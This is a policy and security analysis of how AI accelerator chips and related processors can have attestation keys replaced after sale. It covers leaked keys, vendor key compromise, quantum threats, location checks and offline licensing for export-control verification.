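The alternative is a key that the cloud provider loads onto the chip. According to AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023), AMD assigns each provider one 256-bit seed per processor product and hashes it in a chain to get a key for each firmware version. The provider gets the key material from AMD's key service and loads it with a firmware command, which AMD introduced in November 2022, according to its *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025). The owner of a virtual machine can then receive reports signed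 with the loaded key.

The loaded signing key comes from outside the chip, so it does not depend on what the factory wrote into the fuses. But it still has to reach the right chip through the operator's machines. Shen and Qin explain that AMD protects the delivery with the chip's own versioned key. Someone who had the chip's fused secret could therefore unwrap the loaded key too, so sending a new one would not help.

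A loaded key would also suit compute governance poorly. All of a provider's chips of the same product and firmware version share the key, and its certificate does not identify the individual chip. A regulator could not use it to count chips, because one chip could produce attestations for many. A thief who extracted the key from one server could impersonate all the others that shared it. Asad and colleagues consider loaded keys and chip keys equivalent except that only chip keys identify the chip. That difference may be minor for a cloud customer, but a chip registry has to identify each chip.

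Nvidia's BlueField-3, a processor that handles network traffic in servers, accepts certificates from its customers. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the device keeps Nvidia's certificate chain in slot 0 and can store customers' chains in other slots. One of Nvidia's certificates goes into write-protected memory during production. Each time the device starts, it generates two more, containing hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware. It signs its measurements with the private key for the last one.

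A treaty body could use a customer slot to vouch for a device without relying on Nvidia's root key. But Nvidia does not mention replacing the device's own key, so a new certificate would not help if a thief had copied that key.

Some Nvidia hardware lacks even this option. Nvidia's external roots of trust accept only attestation certificates that lead back to Nvidia's own root, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2025).

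### Android phones and the older models left behind

Google has moved many phones from factory-installed keys to replaceable ones. Banks and other app makers use attestation to check that a phone has genuine secure hardware and unmodified software. Originally, manufacturers installed the attestation keys in the factory and gave the same key to a large batch of phones, so that nobody could use it to track one person. If Google revoked a leaked key, every phone in the batch lost its valid key.

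Google announced a replacement, Remote Key Provisioning, in 2022. Each phone has a permanent device key pair in its secure hardware, and the manufacturer sends the public key to Google from the factory. Later, the phone generates new attestation keys and uses the device key to sign a request for certificates. Google checks the signature against its records and returns short-lived certificates, so the phone repeats the process with new keys.

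A thief who copies one of the attestation keys can use it only until its certificate expires or Google revokes it, and the phone can get a new key. This comes close to what NIST means by re-keying, because the phone generates each new key independently of the last. But a thief who copies the device key can request certificates just as the phone does. Google could block the device key, but that would cut off the genuine phone as well.

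Google made the scheme optional in Android 12 and required it for phones that launched with Android 13. Older phones generally could not join by installing a newer version of Android, because their manufacturers had never registered a device key for them. They still use their factory keys, so app makers have to accept both kinds of phone until the older ones wear out. Deployed H100s are in much the same position as the older phones.

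### Secrets written by the owner

The factory does not have to write every secret in a chip. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own processors. It leaves some fuses blank for the owner.

A Caliptra chip has a device secret from the factory and computes a permanent factory identity from it. After delivery, the owner can write a second random value, called field entropy, into the blank fuses. The chip combines the two values to make a local identity. Someone who copied the device secret at the factory or in transit cannot compute the local identity's key without the field entropy. An operator who wrote the field entropy still could not forge reports without the device secret.

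The owner can re-key the chip only while blank fuses remain. The factory identity key signs the certificate for the local key, so a thief with the device secret can compute the factory key, make up a local key and sign a convincing certificate for it. To guard against this, the owner has to record the genuine local public key when setting up the chip and accept no other. A regulator would have to be present during setup or trust somebody who was.

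Caliptra also lets a vendor prepare several firmware-signing keys in advance and retire one by burning a fuse. The H100 may lack this feature.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits the user rearranges by loading a design file, can change more than any of the other chips described here. They show how far re-keying can go, although they are not the chips that train large AI models. *ShEF* (Zhao, Gao and Kozyrakis, 2021) describes how the two main manufacturers, Xilinx and Intel, protect the design files. Before deploying an FPGA, its owner generates a secret key for decrypting designs and a key pair for signing them. The owner then stores the decryption key and a hash of the public key on the chip, either in fuses, which are permanent, or in battery-backed memory, which the owner can rewrite.

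These keys control which designs the FPGA loads, but to prove anything to a remote verifier, the FPGA also needs a private signing key. Zhao and colleagues' system, ShEF, puts this key in the FPGA's firmware and encrypts the firmware with another key stored on the chip. The manufacturer generates both keys and publishes the public key that matches the signing key.

Because the signing key is part of the firmware, the manufacturer should be able to replace it by issuing new firmware with an unrelated key. Zhao and colleagues do not propose this, but it follows from where they put the key. The replacement would shut out a thief who has only the old signing key, but anyone with the decryption key could decrypt the new firmware and read the new signing key. If the decryption key is in battery-backed memory, it can be replaced too.

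Under compute governance, it matters who chooses an FPGA's decryption key. The manufacturers' standard arrangement assumes a trustworthy owner who sets up the FPGA in a secure place before sending it somewhere hostile. But a data-centre operator under an export control or a treaty is both the owner and the party the verifier distrusts. If the operator chose the decryption key, it could decrypt the firmware, extract the signing key and forge reports.

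### What nobody can replace

All of these designs depend on code that nobody can change after manufacture. On AMD's processors, for example, the boot ROM reads the fused secret and hides it from later code, and a flaw in that ROM could expose the secret whatever the firmware version. FPGAs also start from a boot ROM, although they are flexible in almost every other way.

Most of the designs also depend on a permanent secret, but an FPGA that keeps its keys in battery-backed memory does not have to. Its decryption key, its signing key and the hash it uses to check designs can all be replaced, which would satisfy even a strict definition of re-keying. But once all the old secrets are lost or stolen, the vendor can no longer recognise the chip remotely. Somebody the verifier trusts then has to be with the chip when the new keys are loaded, as the manufacturer was in the factory.

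The permanent secret therefore makes remote re-keying possible. An Android phone uses its device key to request a new certificate, and an AMD chip uses its own key to receive a loaded key.

Chips therefore differ in how fully they can be re-keyed. The table compares the designs by what a thief can copy before re-keying no longer helps. It assumes the verifier rejects the old keys once they have been replaced.

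| Design | What can change after sale | What stays fixed | A change shuts out a thief who copied | It does not shut out a thief who copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Probably the attestation key, through a firmware update | Identity key and boot ROM | The attestation key, if the chip computes it from firmware measurements | The identity key |
| AMD's original static key | Firmware and the key that checks it | Fused secret, endorsement key and boot ROM | Neither secret | The endorsement key or the fused secret |
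| AMD's versioned key | The signing key, when the version number rises | Fused secret and boot ROM | An older version's key or seed | The fused secret |
| Graphcore's prototype | The platform and attestation keys, when firmware changes | Device secret, card identity key and first bootloader | The platform or attestation key | The card identity key or the device secret |
| AMD's loaded key | The key that a provider's chips share | Each chip's fused secret and boot ROM | The loaded key, if AMD issues one from a new seed | The fused secret |
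| Nvidia BlueField-3 | Customer certificates, and probably the signing key when firmware changes | Nvidia's production certificate and, as far as Nvidia documents, the key it covers | Probably an older signing key | The device's own key |
| Android Remote Key Provisioning | Attestation keys and their certificates | Device key and boot ROM | An attestation key | The device key |
| Caliptra | The local identity, while blank fuses remain | Device secret, factory identity and boot ROM | The device secret alone, if the owner has recorded the genuine local key | The device secret and the owner's latest value |
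| FPGA with ShEF | The signing key, and the decryption key if it is in battery-backed memory | Boot ROM and any keys in fuses | The signing key | The decryption key, unless somebody replaces that as well |

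## What can be repaired when a key leaks or its cryptography ages?

A thief who copies one H100's identity key can forge reports for that chip and no other. Attestation can also fail for thousands of chips at once, and the remedy depends on what went wrong. There are five main failures:

- Somebody copies the secret key of one chip.
- A design flaw lets operators extract the keys of a whole generation of chips.
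- The vendor's firmware-signing key leaks, so an outsider can sign code that the chips accept.
- An intruder takes over a certificate authority, a system that signs certificates for the vendor, and uses it to certify keys that belong to no real chip.
- The signature algorithm becomes breakable, so an attacker can work out secret keys from public ones.

The vendor can respond by revoking certificates, issuing new ones, publishing a firmware update or replacing chips.

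| Failure | Revocation | New certificate | Firmware update | Replacing the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied chip key | Stops the forgeries, but also the genuine chip's reports | Repairs nothing if it covers the same key | Helps only if the copied key changes with the firmware | Repairs it |
| Generation-wide flaw | Stops the forgeries only if it covers every affected chip | Repairs nothing if it covers the same keys | Helps if the chips have versioned keys and their fixed secrets are safe | Repairs it if the new model lacks the flaw |
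| Leaked firmware-signing key | Works only if the chip can be told to reject the key | Does not change which firmware the chip accepts | Helps if the chip has a spare key or an updatable list of keys | Repairs it |
| Compromised certificate authority | Shuts out the fake chips, and genuine ones until they have new certificates | Repairs it | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |
| Breakable algorithm | Cannot separate forgeries from genuine reports | Helps only if the chip has a key for a new algorithm | May add a new algorithm, if the chip has a suitable secret | Repairs it if the new chip uses a safe algorithm throughout |

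### Why certifying a copied key again repairs nothing

Suppose a thief copies an H100's identity key. Nvidia's certificate for the chip contains the matching public key and identifies it as belonging to a genuine H100. The thief can use the copied key to certify their own attestation key, then use that key to sign false reports. The verifier accepts the reports because their signatures trace back to Nvidia.

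If Nvidia revokes the certificate, the forgeries fail, but they work again if it issues a new certificate for the same chip. The new certificate has a different serial number and perhaps a later expiry date, but it has to contain the same public key because the chip's identity key cannot change. The thief's copy of the private key therefore still matches. The thief does not need to steal the new certificate, because certificates are not secret.

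The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware standards, has a draft specification for issuing a new identity certificate for a device's existing key pair. The device can prove that it holds the secret key by signing the request, but this proof does not help after a leak, because a thief who has copied the key can sign the same request. The procedure is useful when a certificate has expired or the owner wants a different authority to vouch for the device, as long as the key is still secret. The draft does not cover revocation.

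The revoked H100 therefore has to stay revoked. If a GPU's certificate chain fails the revocation check, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and "obtain a replacement".

That advice works for a cloud customer, but a regulator has to consider that the operator could still use the revoked chip for undeclared work. The regulator would want to collect the old chip, or see it destroyed, before the operator received a new one. An operator in a country under export controls might also need a licence for the replacement.

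The theft of only the attestation key may be easier to repair if the H100 derives that key from its firmware, because a firmware update would then replace it. After the update, the verifier would remove the old firmware from its reference values and so reject the old key, whose certificate is tied to that firmware. Gu and colleagues describe revocation checks that start with the device identity certificate, one level above the attestation certificate, so Nvidia's revocation service apparently would not flag the old key.

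All of this assumes that somebody notices the theft. Copying a key need not affect how the genuine chip works. If an outside thief uses the copy, the verifier might see what appears to be one chip answering from two places at once. An operator who copies its own chip's key can avoid this by letting only the computer with the copied key answer while the real chip does something else.

Revocation can be slow even after someone notices a compromised machine. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, notes that someone must first report the machine to the vendor, which may then take time to act. Sakurai proposes that organisations keep their own revocation lists so they can respond sooner. A treaty body could do the same without Nvidia's permission. Its list should identify chips by something permanent, such as the H100's identity key, because attestation keys on many processors change with firmware updates.

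### Twenty copied keys, or a flaw in 100,000 chips

Suppose a regulator oversees 100,000 chips of one model, each costing $30,000 to replace. An investigation finds that an employee at a repair centre copied the identity keys of 20 specific chips. The regulator revokes the certificates of those chips, and the other 99,980 are unaffected. Replacing the 20 chips costs $600,000. If their owners did nothing wrong, the vendor or the regulator could pay.

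Now suppose researchers find a flaw in the boot ROM that lets any operator extract the identity key from its own chips. Operators have copied 20 keys, as before, but nobody knows which ones. Examining the chips does not reveal this because copying left no trace.

Revoking all 100,000 certificates would stop the forgeries, but it would cut off 4,999 uncompromised chips for every one whose key was copied. Replacing all the chips would cost $3 billion. If the regulator revokes nothing, it can no longer tell whether a report from that chip model is genuine. There are also options between revoking every certificate and revoking none.

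| Regulator's choice | Effect on forgeries | Cost to law-abiding operators |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke every certificate now | Stops them | All 100,000 chips fail attestation, and any work that depends on it stops |
| Set a deadline for replacing the chips | Lets them continue until the deadline | Operators can spread out the $3 billion, but must retire working chips early |
| Require a firmware update | Does not stop them, because the flaw exposed the fixed secret | Downtime and testing, for little benefit |
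| Accept reports only from sites that inspectors visit | Makes them riskier, depending on how good the inspections are | Staff time, restrictions on access to machines, and some loss of confidentiality |
| Keep accepting reports as weak evidence | Does not stop them | No direct cost, but honest operators have to compete with cheats |

A firmware update would be the best choice if the flaw were in firmware, the chips had versioned keys and nobody had accessed the fixed secret. Each chip would then get a new key, and operators would lose perhaps a few hours of work. The ability to replace keys this way is the main practical advantage of versioned keys.

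If the flaw is in the boot ROM, setting a deadline for replacing the chips is probably the least bad choice for commercial data centres. The deadline has to allow for the supply of replacements. If the vendor can supply 5,000 a month, replacing all 100,000 chips takes 20 months. In the meantime, the regulator would need to inspect at least the operators it trusts least.

Mass revocation would also be politically difficult, so a regulator with no other response to a common flaw will often do nothing. Honest operators would lose far more than cheats and would lobby against it. The vendor would have a reason to play down the flaw, and researchers might face pressure not to publish.

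### The findings of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have already demonstrated generation-wide failures. In October 2025, The Hacker News reported that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix had recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel processors. In 2026, Shen and Qin showed that they could recover the root secret from AMD's Milan processors and forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

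The 2025 finding also affects Nvidia's GPUs, although the researchers did not need the GPU's own key. An attacker with the main processor's attestation key can pretend that the processor is hosting a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News quoted the researchers as saying that attackers could then run AI workloads without the usual protections. The combined attestation can therefore fail even if an H100's fused key remains secret.

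The Intel machines were already up to date, so a stricter minimum firmware version would not have excluded them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says a forged report with nonsensical measurements received Intel's highest trust rating. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research.

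AMD's versioned keys do not help once a Milan chip's fused secret has leaked, because anyone with the secret can compute the key for every version. Asad and colleagues note that AMD patched the vulnerability the attack first relied on. But a verifier cannot use attestation to confirm that a particular Milan chip is patched, because an operator who already has the secret can forge a report that it is.

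Intel and AMD declined to treat the 2025 finding as a flaw in their products. According to The Hacker News, AMD said it had no plans to mitigate it because physical attacks were outside the scope of its design. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its "previous out of scope statement" for such attacks. SecurityWeek reported that the companies had given the same answer to two related findings earlier that year.

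A repair would be difficult in any case. Sakurai writes that it would require changing the memory-encryption hardware inside the processor, and that waiting for that was not realistic as of 2026. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, but The Hacker News said these were likely to be expensive.

AMD gave a different reason for not acting on the Milan finding. Shen and Qin reported the first part of their work in January 2026. AMD acknowledged it, asked them to keep it confidential until 12 May, and issued a security brief. On 8 April, they reported recovering the root secret. Three weeks later, AMD replied that its internal expert did not believe "any action is necessary", because the attack depended on a vulnerability AMD had already disclosed.

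AMD could not have cited physical access as its reason, because Shen and Qin carried out the whole attack in software. Its reply may be a sensible answer to whether AMD had a new bug to fix. But after this finding, a verifier should not believe a report from a Milan chip without other evidence if the chip's holder might want to forge one.

### Does the exclusion hold when the operator is the party being checked?

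Asad and colleagues explain why AMD's design leaves physical attacks out of scope. The design treats the cloud company's software as hostile but trusts the company not to attack the hardware. The company that runs the software usually also owns the building, so the customer has to trust the same company whose software it distrusts. Asad and colleagues say the recent physical attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to leave such attacks out.

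This is reasonable for a cloud customer because the cloud provider has little reason to tamper with its own servers, and its guards and locked doors keep other attackers out.

Under compute governance, those guards work for the party being checked. The equipment used in the 2025 research cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News, a tiny fraction of the price of a rack of AI chips. The attack that vendors exclude is therefore the one a regulator has most reason to worry about.

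The Ethereum forum post is about blockchain networks that already face this problem. They let strangers contribute machines and rely on attestation to check them, so the person with physical access may also have a reason to cheat.

Sakurai's remedy is for a trusted organisation to certify that a machine is on its premises, which can help customers avoid machines in unknown hands. But the proposal explicitly does not address attackers who can physically access the organisation's own machines, so it does not help if the organisation itself is the suspect.

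How much this matters depends on the operator. A national regulator supervising a large public company can also use fines, inspections and reports from whistleblowers, and employees needed for the forgery might refuse to help. A treaty body checking a rival government has much less to rely on, because the government can order its staff to help and punish anyone who talks. In that setting, a verifier should assume the operator will attempt any physical attack it can afford.

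Nvidia promises more protection against physical attacks than Intel or AMD. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including attacks that use devices attached to the memory or to the connection between processor and GPU. "Sophisticated physical attacks" remain out of scope. But Nvidia's confidential mode needs an Intel or AMD processor, and those companies do not promise protection against devices attached to the processor's memory, so the combined system has only the weaker guarantee.

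A chipmaker can sometimes respond to a physical attack by updating firmware. After a different attack on memory, AMD used firmware to add a check that runs when the machine starts, and the attestation report now shows whether the check finished, Asad and colleagues write. The flaw from October 2025, however, requires new hardware.

### When the vendor's own keys leak

A leak at the vendor can affect every chip it has sold, but one of the two main kinds of leak is much harder to repair than the other.

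A leak of the firmware-signing key is harder to repair. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs check the first stage of their GSP firmware with a 3072-bit RSA signature. RSA is an older public-key signature scheme based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Anyone with Nvidia's secret key for these signatures could sign altered firmware that the chips would run.

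Attestation might still catch the altered firmware. If the code that starts the firmware measures it correctly, the hash will not match Nvidia's reference values. This protection fails if the altered firmware can access the identity key. Nvidia's patents suggest that the SEC2 processor can read that key, so a leak of the key that signs SEC2's firmware could let every operator copy the identity keys of its own chips. The vendor would then also face a generation-wide failure.

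AMD's versioned keys are more exposed to this kind of leak because they depend on the firmware's version number. Someone with AMD's signing key could give altered firmware the current number, and the chip would derive the current attestation key for it. Shen and Qin suggest mixing the public key that checks the firmware into the derivation of the attestation keys. If AMD then moved to a new signing key, firmware signed with the leaked one would no longer get the same attestation keys. Shen and Qin also consider using a hash of the firmware itself, as in the DICE standard, but AMD could then no longer sign with older versions' keys or release several builds under one version number.

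The vendor also has to make the chips reject the leaked key. The Linux documentation describes the H100's signature check but no way to replace the key behind it. Personal computers are more flexible. The UEFI Forum's standard for PC start-up firmware (2026) describes one list of software signers that a PC accepts and another of those it blocks, and authenticated updates can change both.

Such updates take work even when nobody is hostile. The UEFI Forum has also had to deal with secure-boot keys from 2011 expiring on PCs already in use. A regulator would face the further risk that an operator refuses the update, so it would need the attestation report to show which list the chip is using.

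A compromised certificate authority is easier to repair because the chips' own secrets are still safe. The intruder can invent key pairs and certify them as genuine H100s, but cannot sign as any existing chip. Nvidia kept the public half of each chip's identity key, so it could carry out the following steps without touching a chip:

1. It sets up a new authority with a new key.
2. It uses that authority to certify every genuine public key on its factory list.
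3. It publishes the new certificates through its online identity service, where verifiers can fetch them.
4. It revokes the compromised authority's certificate.

If Nvidia revoked the authority first, honest operators' chips would fail attestation until it had issued new certificates. If it waited, the fake chips would keep passing until the revocation. A verifier could reduce this risk by accepting only chips it knew about before the intrusion.

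The damage depends on which certificate authority the intruder reached. For the security chips in its network switch trays, Nvidia describes a common root authority, an intermediate authority at its headquarters, and separate authorities for individual factories. An intruder in one factory's system could therefore certify fake devices only under that factory's authority, which Nvidia could revoke without revoking the others.

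A compromised root key would be worse because verifiers rely on stored copies of the root certificate. Each verifier would have to replace its copy and could not trust an announcement signed only with the old key. But there are far fewer verifiers than chips, and the verifiers want the repair to succeed.

If the intruder added false public keys to the factory list, Nvidia would certify the fake chips again. A regulator that had kept its own registry since the chips were sold could spot the additions.

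Gu and colleagues describe a separate certificate chain, with its own root, for Nvidia's reference values. An intruder who could sign the files containing those values could approve altered firmware or make good firmware fail. Nvidia could repair this without changing the chips too, by revoking the certificate and signing the correct files again.

### Quantum computers and fixed algorithms

Cryptography can become too weak even when no key leaks. In February 2025, according to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, Google found that AMD was using an insecure hash to check microcode, the updatable code that controls the processor's instructions. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode. AMD responded with updates that raised the version numbers, according to Shen and Qin. This kind of repair works when the vendor can update the faulty check and the chip's fixed secret is still safe.

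A large quantum computer would be much harder to deal with, because it could work out the secret key from the public key for both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Nobody is publicly known to have one that can do this for keys of the size chips use, but governments have begun to plan for it.

The H100 uses a 384-bit elliptic-curve key for its identity and 3072-bit RSA for its firmware checks. AMD's processors sign attestation reports with 384-bit keys using ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme.

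NIST has set out dates for retiring these algorithms. Doroz, in *Accelerated Quantum Supercomputing and PQC*, a 2025 conference presentation, shows the timetable as it stood then:

| Strength against ordinary computers | Example | Deprecated | Disallowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | 2048-bit RSA | 2030 | 2035 |
| 128 bits | 3072-bit RSA | No earlier date | 2035 |

A strength of 128 bits means that the best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. The H100's 384-bit identity key has a strength of about 192 bits, so 2035 is the relevant date for both its identity and its firmware checks. The extra strength gives little protection against a quantum computer, so NIST would retire the stronger keys as well.

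An H100 sold in 2023 will be 12 years old in 2035, and most commercial operators will probably have replaced theirs by then. But Blackwell GPUs use the same 3072-bit RSA check, and operators are still installing them. A treaty might also have to cover old chips for longer than any company would want to run them. A powerful government could have a quantum computer able to break RSA before the public knew about it, so a verifier may want to move away from RSA earlier than NIST requires.

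The replacements include ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, NIST-standardised signature algorithms that cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. Nvidia could adopt one of them for its certificate authorities and reference values without changing any chips. But each chip would still sign its reports with an elliptic-curve key, so an attacker with a capable quantum computer could forge a report without breaking the stronger signatures.

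The H100 has more than enough computing power for the new algorithms. Nvidia says one H100 can produce a million ML-DSA signatures per second. But an ordinary program produces those signatures on the main part of the GPU, which has no access to the identity key. To move the chip's identity to ML-DSA, Nvidia would need new firmware for the small security processor that can read the key. That firmware would have to handle much larger messages, because an ML-DSA signature at the security level Nvidia tested is 3,309 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for the chip's current signatures.

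The new firmware would also need a suitable secret. It could derive an ML-DSA key from the fused identity key. But the fused key is the elliptic-curve secret key, and an attacker with a quantum computer could recover it from the public key in the chip's certificate. The attacker could then repeat the derivation and get the ML-DSA key too.

This would not happen on a chip that hashes its fused secret before making the elliptic-curve key, as AMD's processors do. An attacker with a quantum computer could recover that key but could not practically reverse the hash to get the fused secret. New firmware could therefore derive a safe ML-DSA key from the same secret, as long as nobody had already stolen that secret. Gu and colleagues mention a fused secret that the H100 uses to derive its attestation key, but do not make clear whether it is separate from the identity key. If it is separate, the H100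 might be able to do the same.

Somebody would then have to certify the new key. While the elliptic-curve signature is still safe, the chip could use its old identity key to sign the new public key, and Nvidia could check the signature and issue an ML-DSA certificate. The operator would have to install the firmware before attackers can break the old algorithm. After that, they could forge that signature, and a chip that missed the deadline could not prove its identity remotely.

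A chip with a new identity would still start from its old boot ROM. If the boot ROM checks firmware with an algorithm that a quantum computer can break, an attacker with one could sign altered firmware and use it to extract the new identity's secret. Nvidia might be able to strengthen the checks made by later firmware, but not the check in the boot ROM. A participant in an online discussion about *Post-Quantum Cryptography* made the same argument about devices in general, writing that software updates can't repair a system if an attacker can break the keys in its ROM or fuses.

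New chips can avoid the problem if their designers build post-quantum algorithms into the boot ROM. Samsung's *Where Trust Begins* describes post-quantum secure boot for its Exynos phone processors. Public evidence gives no reason to expect a complete migration for the H100, so a verifier should plan to stop relying on its signatures before a quantum computer can forge them.

The verifier's archive would also be at risk. Suppose a treaty body keeps signed reports from 2026 as evidence of how a developer used its chips. Once someone can recover the old keys, they can forge reports that appear to date from 2026, and the treaty body can no longer tell from the signatures alone which reports are genuine. To prevent this, the treaty body can hash its archive, sign the hash with ML-DSA, and give dated copies to other parties before the old signatures become forgeable. It can do this without help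 from Nvidia or the operators.

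## Can new rules be added to chips already sold?

In 2027 a government may want a rule that nobody planned for when Nvidia shipped the first H100s. It might want every advanced chip to report its location daily, or to stop working unless a regulator has approved its owner. There are three ways to impose such a rule on a chip already in a data centre. The verifier can change which reports it accepts, the vendor can issue signed firmware or software that contains the rule, or the chip can depend on a licence that expires.

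None of these requires a new identity key, but all of them depend to some extent on the operator's cooperation.

| Route | If the operator refuses | Main leverage | Effect on a smuggled chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier changes what it accepts | The chip keeps working, but its reports fail | Customers, contracts and export approvals that depend on passing | None |
| The vendor issues signed firmware or software | The chip keeps working on the old version | Driver support, warranties and access to new chips | None, unless the holder installs it |
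| The chip needs a licence that expires | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | The use of the chip itself | Stops it, if the licensing firmware was on the chip before it disappeared |

### What happens if the operator says no

A regulator could announce that from January it will accept an H100's attestation report only if the chip runs the newest firmware and reports every day. The rule would affect only operators who want something that requires an accepted report.

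Future chips are probably the most valuable thing a government can withhold. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each to Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, on the condition that both companies meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* describes a November 2026 rule that extended this leverage to more buyers by requiring export licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The department could in principle use such licences to set conditions on a buyer's older chips too.

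The second route requires the vendor to write new firmware and the operator to install it. An operator who refuses can stay on the old version, which still has a valid signature. But Nvidia ships some of the H100's firmware with its drivers, so an operator who wants bug fixes or support for new AI software has to accept whatever else is in the package. Nvidia could also end the warranty on chips without the update. This pressure builds slowly, because a cluster with a working driver can keep training models for years.

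Nvidia or a reseller can require a buyer by contract to install updates, but the contract doesn't bind somebody who later buys the chips from a smuggler.

If the operator does nothing, a chip that needs a licence stops working by itself, whereas under the first two routes it keeps working until somebody finds a way to penalise its owner. But an ordinary H100 does not check for a licence, so the operator first has to install firmware that does. The operator has to agree to this only once and cannot easily reverse the decision afterwards.

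The vendor has much more control over a chip before selling it. CNAS suggested putting an early version of a licence on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. For later chips, it proposed a dedicated security module that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was up to date. Users would then have to install each new rule to keep their chips running. CNAS estimated that developing adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years.

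### Checking location by signal delay

A verifier can add a location check largely from outside the chip, because an H100 can already sign a reply to a fresh challenge. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that a software-only version was feasible and would probably cost less than $1 million. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s.

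The verifier needs "landmark" servers at known locations. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark receives a chip's signed reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

How much a fast reply shows about a chip's location depends on where the server is. Kuala Lumpur is nearly 1,900 kilometres from Hainan, the nearest large part of China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there shows that the chip is not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. The same reply to a server in Hanoi shows very little, because Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border.

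The chip is usually much closer than the limit. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce 1,500 kilometres to 1,000. But a verifier that uses the lower figure assumes that the operator has no faster connection, such as a microwave link. The chip also needs time to sign. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 6, and the chip is within 900 kilometres. Subtracting the signing time is safe only if the operator cannot make the signature arrive sooner than the verifier expects.

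A slow reply gives the regulator a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that a chip is away from its approved site, because congestion or a badly placed server can also cause delays. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using delay checks first and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections. It also notes that delay checks offer limited visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, so a regulator would want to set a date by which each chip must first reply from its approved site.

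The method could have exposed the smuggler who moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China, because the chips' replies would have taken too long to reach a server in Kuala Lumpur.

But the check depends on the identity key, because only the signature shows which chip answered. If the smuggler had copied all 2,400 identity keys, one ordinary computer in Malaysia could have answered for every chip. Copied attestation keys would also work, at least until the chips' attestation keys changed. More landmarks would not help, because they would all accurately measure the distance to that computer instead of to the chips.

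### A licence for chips that already exist

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed a licence that Nvidia might be able to add to the H100 without changing its hardware. He called it offline licensing, because a chip can use it without an internet connection. The owner can send the chip's identifier to the regulator by email and load the licence by hand.

Each licence is a small signed file. It names one chip, carries a licence number and grants a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that time the chip's work. Petrie's example grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At about 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an H100, this would last just under a week. The chip would work as follows:

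1. At start-up, the chip looks in its memory for a licence with its own identifier, a valid signature from the regulator and a number higher than any it has used before.
2. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the granted cycles to an internal meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

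Petrie's design relies on three features that he inferred from Nvidia's product brief for one H100 model, the NVL. The chip must reject firmware without a valid signature, or the owner could install a version that ignores licences. It must also have rollback protection, a counter that only increases and blocks older firmware, or the owner could reinstall a version from before licensing began. Finally, it needs memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite, to record which licences it has used.

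The brief attributes secure boot, rollback protection and "key revocation" to a component called the CEC, which appears to be the security controller that some boards have outside the GPU. Petrie's design may therefore rely partly on a component that other H100 boards may lack and that an attacker with physical access might be able to bypass. The term "key revocation" suggests that the controller can stop trusting a firmware-signing key, but it doesn't show whether the checks inside the GPU can do the same.

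Petrie could not tell how much spare secure memory the H100 has, but guessed that it might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could run on weekly licences for less than two years. Monthly licences would last about eight years, but a smuggled chip could then work for up to a month after the regulator cut it off. Restarts would use up the bits faster, because a chip loses its remaining allowance when it powers off and needs a new licence when it starts again. A chip that restarted every week would run out of bits in about two years, even on monthly licences.

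As an alternative, Petrie proposed that the chip generate a random request each time it starts and that the regulator sign it. The chip would not have to remember old licences, but every restart would depend on the regulator's reply.

A copied identity key would not let an operator forge licences. The chip checks them with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware, and only the regulator has the matching secret key. If a chip's identity key has leaked, licensing is therefore more robust than a location check. The vendor could also change the regulator's public key through a firmware update.

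But the regulator still needs attestation to find out whether a chip has installed the licensing firmware. Petrie wanted each report to show that the rollback counter had advanced, which prevents the old firmware from running. An operator with a copied identity key could forge that report and leave the real chip on its old firmware. Petrie also wanted attestation to show that owners were using their licences. The licences have no calendar date, so an owner could otherwise stockpile them in case the regulator stopped issuing new ones. An operator with a copied key could hide a stockpile by forging these reports too.

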